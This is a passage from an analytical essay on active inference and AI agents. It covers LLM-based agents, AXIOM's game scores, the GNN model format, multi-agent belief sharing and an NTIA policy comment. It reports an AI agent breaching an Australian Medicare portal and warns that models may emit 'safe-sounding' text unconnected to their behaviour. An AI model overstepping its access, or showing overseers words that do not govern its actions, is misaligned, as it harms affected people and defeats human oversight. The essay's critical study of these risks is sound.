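Wen's two proposals add the preferences from outside. In the first, *The Missing Reward* (2025), a language model serves as the generative model and active inference supplies the decision rule. The language model generates possible explanations of the situation and possible actions, and the agent takes the action with the lowest expected free energy. Builders of active inference agents have usually had to write out by hand how every hidden state relates to every observation, which becomes unworkable outside small worlds. A language model would spare them much of this work because it has already learned many of these relationships from text.

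Wen gives the example of an automated lab assistant that detects an indicator turning yellow during an enzyme test. Its free energy jumps from 0.5 to 3.2, and it concludes with 94% confidence that the sample has become acidic. It then scores three options: 0.2 for measuring the acidity and correcting it slowly, 0.4 for asking a human, and 0.6 for adding base immediately. It chooses the first because it has the lowest score.

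The assistant avoids spills because someone wrote "avoid spills" into its preferences. Wen says that this takes no "reward engineering", whereas the designer of a reward would have to foresee every hazard, but whoever writes preferences has to foresee hazards too. The scores are only illustrative, and Wen leaves open how an agent would calculate expected free energy from sentences. A modest change in the scores would make the assistant ask a human first.

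The second proposal puts the agent's beliefs and preferences into plain language as well. The four components that *Active Inferants* stored as numbers (A, B, C and D) become sentences, such as "Applying the 'rotate' operation transforms patterns clockwise by 90 degrees". Many such agents work in layers, passing preferences down from humans at the top and reports of prediction errors back up. To assess itself, an agent reasons in words through two equivalent formulas for free energy and repeats the analysis until the conclusions agree.

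An overseer could read what an agent believes and wants, but this helps only if the sentences determine what the agent does. Wen raises this problem against a rival method, Constitutional AI, warning that a model may learn to produce "safe-sounding" text that has no bearing on its behaviour. The same could happen here, because a language model would write the beliefs, interpret them and judge whether the two analyses agree. Since both analyses would come from one model, their agreement would be weak evidence that either is true.

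Neither proposal comes with an experiment. Wen calls the first paper conceptual and writes that the second "remains conceptual", with tests on an earlier ARC benchmark left for future work. One of the motives has also weakened, because Astra now explores and plans well in games it has never seen. Wen had argued that language models fell short in exploration and long-range planning and that active inference was what they lacked. The case for readable beliefs does not depend on those weaknesses.

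### Superintelligence and abuse

The signatories reject talk of superintelligence largely because they think people misunderstand what intelligence is. Their complaint about loose language is reasonable, but a system's danger depends on what it can do, which people can measure without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. Some definitions are also precise enough to test. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses its games to measure how far AI systems fall short.

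The warning about abuse and negligence has held up better, although the worst incidents need not involve a malicious user. Linford (2026), in *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*, recounts that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in 2026 and that Australia learned of it only months later. This could be called negligent application, but it is also a small case of a system doing harm through its own actions, the kind of failure that people worried about extinction have in mind. The breach reveals little about how likely a catastrophe is, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction.

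Researchers who use active inference disagree about the danger. Wen takes seriously the possibility that a system has the wrong goals and nobody notices until it does damage, and cites the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a machine that harms everyone by pursuing a trivial goal. Kulveit and colleagues see "profound societal implications and risks" in language models that become active agents. The letter contains no estimate of the probability of extinction and no argument that it is negligible. Its signatories could fairly ask those who fear the worst for better evidence, but a lack of good evidence would not show that AI is safe.

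### The forecast and AXIOM

It is surprising that Friedman signed this forecast. He told Hiott that the theory implies nothing about any particular system, so it cannot guarantee that systems built on it will vastly outperform all others. Only results can support the forecast, and the best-documented ones come from AXIOM, the game-playing system from VERSES.

AXIOM, a system described by Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), first divides each frame of a game into objects. It sorts these into types by colour and shape, and learns a small set of motions, such as falling or bouncing, that all objects share. It also learns which encounters between objects change their motion or earn points. When an observation doesn't fit its model, it adds a component, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant components. To act, it simulates possible plans and picks the one with the lowest expected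 free energy.

The team tested it on ten simple games of its own design, each with 10,000 steps of play. The baselines were two reinforcement learners known for learning from little data, BBF and DreamerV3. These are the average total scores over ten runs, where higher is better:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without the information term | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
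| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the best average in six games, tied for best in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues write that it equalled or beat both baselines in every game, but their own figures for Cross and Drive contradict this. AXIOM's lead in Gold and Hunt is still very large.

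The middle column is relevant to the argument about curiosity. Without the information term, AXIOM's average rose in eight of the ten games, and it would have beaten both baselines in nine. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are not. Heins and colleagues explain that the term draws the agent towards informative situations that lose it points. AXIOM also learns from the same game points as the baselines, so the experiment does not compare preferences with reward. The team acknowledges that it engineered AXIOM's assumptions about objects by hand.

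Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses' AXIOM*, reran the comparison with DreamerV3 and got almost the same scores for AXIOM, which was ahead in seven games and behind in Cross, Drive and Impact. They call this an independent validation, but Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES. The other two worked for Soothsayer Analytics, which VERSES signed as a reseller in June 2025, according to a headline on MarketBeat. The rerun is good evidence that the code produces the published scores, but weaker evidence that the comparison was fair.

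It also casts doubt on VERSES's advertised claim that AXIOM reached competence in 3,175 steps and DreamerV3 in 24,207. Deshpande and colleagues applied what they describe as VERSES's definition of baseline competence and found that AXIOM took 2,063 steps on average. Averaging their ten figures for DreamerV3 gives 2,067, though this excludes two of the hundred DreamerV3 runs, which never reached baseline competence. The threshold is also low, and AXIOM's advantage shows at higher standards. In Gold, for instance, only three of ten DreamerV3 runs reached the benchmark set for that game.

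AXIOM's model would easily fit on a phone, since it has between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, against 420 million for DreamerV3. Running it there could be harder, because updating the model and planning took between 270 and 552 milliseconds per step on an A100, a data-centre chip. That is about a quarter to a half of DreamerV3's time, but at least twice that of BBF, which does not plan. The signatories have a point about the energy that biology saves. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses about 0.07 cents' worth of electricity per game attempted, while Astra's best run cost almost $19,000 for the whole set. The second figure is a price that covers much more than electricity, but the gap is still enormous. Nobody has shown that active inference closes it, and Wen, who expects active inference to save energy, calls this an open question.

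AXIOM corrects itself only in a limited sense. When the experimenters changed the colours of objects halfway through a game, its score dipped and then recovered as it learned the new types. It revised its beliefs about the game, but its goal of scoring points stayed the same. The systems promised in the letter would also correct their goals, which would require some standard for judging whether a goal is wrong.

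The company AIX Global Innovations has a system called Seed IQ that minimises free energy. The company's *ARC AGI BENCHMARK* reports that Seed IQ completed all 20 levels of three public ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026 and scored 95% after the organisers made one of them harder. It took 681 actions in total, fewer than the human baseline in each game. The first of these results appeared on an unverified leaderboard, and the developers had access to the games beforehand. AIX pointed out that no agent on the official leaderboard had passed 0.50% by the end of March, and blamed a "structural failure" of systems that depend on learned patterns. Astra's scores later that year, on games outside the public set, refute that diagnosis.

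The forecast has failed on its own timescale. Three years on, a centralized language model holds the record on a test of exploration and world-modelling, where active inference should be at its strongest. In June 2026, VERSES, the main company trying to prove otherwise, announced that it would end its AI research and development, citing its limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product and the time it would need to earn revenue (VERSES, 2026). Friston resigned as its chief science officer. This is not evidence against the theory, since a company with a sound idea can still run out of money, but it leaves AXIOM without the company that built it.

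## Readable models, mixed teams and accountability

Friedman wants people to describe agents in a form that others can inspect, and this practical side of his case does not depend on AXIOM's scores. On No Way Out, he said that treating a computer, a person or a team as a system with perception coming in and action going out helps people combine such systems in "legible and modular, interpretable ways".

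His main tool for this is Generalized Notation Notation (GNN), a plain-text format for writing down generative models. *Generalized Notation Notation for Active Inference Models* (Smékal and Friedman, 2023) introduced it because researchers described their models in a mix of prose, equations, diagrams and code, which made the models hard to share and build on.

### What a model file states

A GNN file is a text document with headings. *GNN Source File Structure*, the project's guide to the format, lists sections for the variables and their sizes, the connections between them, their starting values, the equations and the treatment of time. Another section links each symbol to a term in the institute's ontology, so a reader who doesn't know what C stands for can find "C=Preference". The author can add a plain-language caption and a cryptographic signature that records where the file came from.

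The lever machine from the comparison with reward can be described in a few lines. The table adapts the notation of *Step-by-Step*, a set of example files from the institute.

| Section | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | s[2,1] | The machine is in state 1 or state 2 |
| Variables | o[2,1] | The agent observes payment or no payment |
| Variables | π=[2] | The agent can pull lever A or lever B |
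| Variables | A[2,2,2] | The chance of each observation, given the state and the lever |
| Connections | D-s, s-A, π-A, A-o | The observation depends on the state and the lever |
| Connections | C>G, G>π | Preferences affect expected free energy, which affects the choice |
| Starting values | D={0.5,0.5} | The agent considers both states equally likely |
| Starting values | C={0.8,0.2} | The agent prefers payment |

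The full file would also list the eight numbers in matrix A (unrelated to lever A), such as the 90% chance that lever B pays in state 1.

Smékal and Friedman want one specification to yield a text, a diagram and a running program, which they call "the Triple Play". The text is the file itself. For the diagram, software draws a node for each variable and a line for each connection. For the program, it reads the sizes and values and fills in the corresponding arrays. pymdp, a Python package for active inference, already uses the letters A, B and D for the same components, so much of the translation is copying numbers. In 2023 this was partly a plan, and they wrote that it needed better rendering software. The project has since built a pipeline that writes and runs code for several simulation packages.

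The institute's own examples show why a readable format is useful and why it isn't enough. *Step-by-Step* transcribes four models from a published tutorial. Only the simplest has any starting values, and it has none for the matrix A, so nobody could run it without adding some. The two models that choose between actions declare a preference with two entries but leave out the numbers. Another model declares B as a 2-by-1 matrix, but it should be 2 by 2, because B gives the chance of moving from each of two states to each of two states. A reader can find all this in a few minutes. A comparison column on the same page, apparently written by a language model, describes one of the models as "a method for robot navigation", although the file doesn't mention a robot.

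### Models with grammatical roles

A model can have different roles in different places. One program may use a model of customer demand to make forecasts while another corrects it. In *CEREBRUM*, Friedman (2025) proposes marking such roles the way many languages mark the roles of nouns. The Latin word for "dog" is *canis* as the subject of a sentence and *canem* as the direct object. According to its published description, the paper treats models as "case-bearing entities" and provides a formal calculus for how they relate and change roles. A project document, *Integrating Generalized Notation Notation (GNN) with CEREBRUM*, outlines how these roles could extend GNN.

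This could help an overseer where programs call and modify one another, by showing which was acting and which was being changed. Someone would still have to write software that stops a model from acting outside its role, because a label doesn't enforce anything. Smithe's *Structured Active Inference* (2024) takes a more mathematical approach to a similar problem. It defines each generative model on an interface, a generalisation of the Markov blanket, to describe agents that use other software or manage other agents.

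The evidence for both of Friedman's tools consists of demonstrations. Smékal and Friedman rewrote existing tutorial models in GNN but did not measure whether readers understood them faster or found more mistakes. CEREBRUM's description mentions no experiment. The Active Inference Institute's code repository, *GeneralizedNotationNotation (GNN)*, had 14 stars and three forks in September 2025, which suggests that few outsiders have adopted it. A simple test of GNN would be to plant errors in a set of models, give half the readers GNN files and the other half ordinary code, and count the errors each group finds.

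### What an inspector can learn

Readability is most useful for checking an agent's preferences. An inspector can see in a single line whether the lever agent seeks or avoids payment, but a neural network trained on rewards has no such line.

Most of the other numbers are harder to check. The entry A[2,2,2] stands for eight probabilities. With twenty yes-or-no hidden causes, an equally short declaration would stand for about two million. If the agent had learned these probabilities from data, an inspector would learn about as much from reading them as from reading the weights of a neural network, though the inspector would at least know which numbers were preferences and which were beliefs.

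Smékal and Friedman say that people can use GNN while designing a model or afterwards, as documentation. But an inspector can rely on C only if software generates the agent from the GNN file. A signature can show who vouched for the file, but not that the agent behaves as the file describes.

An agent that perfectly matches its published specification may still have bad preferences. A company could specify an agent that prefers users to spend six hours a day on the company's app, publish the specification and implement it faithfully. Readability would make the problem easier to find, but someone would still have to object and have the power to change it.

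Groups are even harder to inspect than single agents. The simulated ants' individual preferences, for example, did not reveal what the colony achieved. *As One and Many* (2024) argues formally that a collective of active inference agents can form a larger agent with its own generative model, provided that the group maintains a Markov blanket. An overseer who had read every member's model file would still need to work out what the group believes.

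### Professor Karl and Research Assistant Joe

Friedman and Smékal (2023), in *Generative Research Teams*, propose research teams in which any role can be filled by a person, a committee or a program, or left empty. They sketch a team of eight, including a research director, a statistical modeller and a "grant forager", but the team they ran had two members, both AutoGPT agents. These are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model to plan and carry out a task. The agents were assigned a 500-word report on active inference, with references. "Professor Karl" formulated questions and wrote the report, and only "Research Assistant Joe" could search the web. They communicated through text files in a shared folder.

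Joe collected ten papers and summarised them, and Karl announced that the report was complete. Friedman and Smékal take this as a demonstration of the approach's potential, but do not assess the report's accuracy. Joe wrote in the notes that active inference can produce human-like behaviour "through reward-based learning", which is an odd summary of a theory that Friedman contrasts with reward. Karl was poorly equipped to catch such mistakes because both agents ran on the same language model and Karl had no access to web search.

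The shared folder could have given an overseer a readable record of the work. But the prompt told Joe to delete each request after completing it, so some of the record of who had asked for what would be lost. The team did not run on active inference, and Friedman and Smékal leave modelling such teams that way to future work.

### How agents share beliefs, and errors

*Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which Friedman co-wrote with ten others, describes how active inference agents might cooperate. The paper simulates three sentinels who sit back to back and watch for a visitor, who may be a friend or a predator. Each sees about a third of the horizon, cannot see motion directly and can tell friend from foe only at close range. At each step the sentinels broadcast their beliefs about the visitor, including how confident they are.

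To combine these beliefs, a sentinel multiplies its own probability for each location by the probabilities it hears from the others, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A confident sentinel therefore has more influence than an unsure one, which Friston and colleagues compare to speaking loudly. In the run they show, the visitor walks around the group for eight steps. The first sentinel sees the visitor immediately, and the third quickly works out the location from the first's reports. Without communication, the third stays unsure until it sees the visitor at step five. Sharing slightly hinders the first sentinel, which the others seem to distract at step three. In later simulations, a newcomer learns the group's language by listening, and three agents without a language develop one.

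Friston and colleagues liken the resulting consensus to a "hive mind", because each agent takes on the others' prior beliefs as well as their evidence. To avoid counting a belief twice, they stop agents from hearing themselves, but an agent's belief can still come back to it through another agent.

Suppose two agents are each 60% sure that an object is in the left of two boxes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In each exchange, each agent multiplies its own odds by the other's. The first exchange brings them both to 2.25 to 1, or 69%, the second to 84% and the third to 96%, even though neither has looked in the boxes.

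Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, found this failure in simulation. One of them, Tim Verbelen, had also co-written the sentinel paper. Two agents with a slight initial belief about where an object was became steadily more confident without new evidence. In another run, four agents began with a strong but false belief that the object was at location 1. All four eventually went there and saw no object, but could not rule the location out because what they heard from the others outweighed what they saw.

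Çatal and colleagues propose that agents share only what each new observation implies, and leave out their prior beliefs. In the example with the boxes, both agents would then stay at 60% until one of them looked. This removed both failures in the simulations. Across all starting positions, however, the agents found the object about as often with this method as when they shared whole beliefs, and both methods beat not communicating. So the risk from sharing whole beliefs depends a lot on whether the group starts out wrong.

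The remedy also assumes that the agents are honest and that their observations are independent. Suppose three agents read the same web page, which favours one of two answers and is right 80% of the time. If each reports that answer as separate evidence, a listener who began at 50% becomes more than 98% sure, though the page justifies only 80%. Agents built on one language model, like Karl and Joe, could easily share errors. Making each agent more consistent may not help. In the simulations in *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026), agents that passed on beliefs as well as opinions formed more echo chambers, and requiring the two to cohere produced still more belief echo chambers, though smaller ones.

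*Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, a 2024 paper that Friedman co-wrote, suggests that agents can become aligned with one another if their goals and environments are similar enough. The four agents that agreed on location 1 were also aligned in this sense.

Friedman would class such failures under cognitive security. His example is a driver distracted by a phone. The car works and nobody has hacked it, but the driver no longer knows what is happening on the road. On No Way Out he also discussed deliberate interference with another agent's perception, such as camouflage. He said that organisations should limit surprise caused by poor awareness of a situation, without eliminating novelty. Low surprise is a poor measure of success here, because agents who agree, as in the echo chamber, rarely surprise each other even when they are all wrong. A group needs some members who check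 the world for themselves, and a way for their evidence to influence the group.

### The comment to NTIA

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. It also asked whether rules should be sectoral, horizontal (the same for every sector) or a combination, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Commerce’s NTIA Sets Sights on Developing Federal AI Accountability Policies* (2023). Friedman co-wrote a reply that June on behalf of four organisations, including the Active Inference Institute and a University of Washington initiative on information risk.

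The reply opposed blanket regulation of AI. It argued that the technologies and their uses vary too much for one set of rules, which would have harmful side effects and create new conflicts, and that it is often unclear what counts as harm or who caused it. It favoured a sector-by-sector approach with three main instruments:

- professional regulation, which holds practitioners to the standards of their occupation;
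- data reference standards, which would give people a common way to describe data, including its sources and labels;
- insurance, to manage risks that many parties share.

None of these recommendations depends on active inference. Someone could accept them all while rejecting the free energy principle, which is also compatible with support for a strict licensing regime. The comment is better evidence of Friedman's views on public policy than of what his theory implies, though it is limited evidence even of his views because he wrote it with co-authors.

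The argument is reasonable for most uses of AI, since a hospital regulator knows more about diagnosis than a general AI agency would. It is weaker for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. One such model may serve hospitals, banks and schools, and a fault in it would affect all of them. Sector regulators would each see part of the problem, and none would be responsible for the model itself. Some harms fall outside the sector where a company deployed the system, as when OpenAI's agent breached the Australian Medicare portal. Better records of training data would probably not have prevented that breach.

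Insurance has a related weakness. It works best when losses are frequent and independent, because insurers can then estimate them and spread the cost, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. No insurer could cover the "systemic risk to humanity" that, according to the Center for American Progress's comment to NTIA, developers themselves had warned about. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) put the burden on designers and deployers to demonstrate that their products are safe and effective throughout development and use.

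General rules have drawbacks too. Legislators would have to decide which models count as frontier models, and a threshold based on today's systems could soon be out of date. But rules for a handful of powerful models are not blanket regulation, so someone could accept much of the reply's argument and still want them.

NTIA received over 1,440 comments, by its own count, and responded in March 2024 with *Requisites for AI Accountability*. Like Friedman and his co-authors, NTIA supported sector-specific accountability, but it also called for capacity that works across sectors, obligations that rise with a system's risks and capabilities, and a larger federal role.

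Since the comment and the natural AI letter, the institute has also worked on checking the theory itself against published evidence. *A Living Meta-Analysis Architecture for Active Inference* (2026), with contributors from the institute and MIT, describes software that extracts claims from the literature and scores the evidence for individual hypotheses. The paper presents this as an answer to critics who say that the free energy principle is too general to falsify. The software could help assess specific hypotheses, as long as people check that it interprets the papers correctly.
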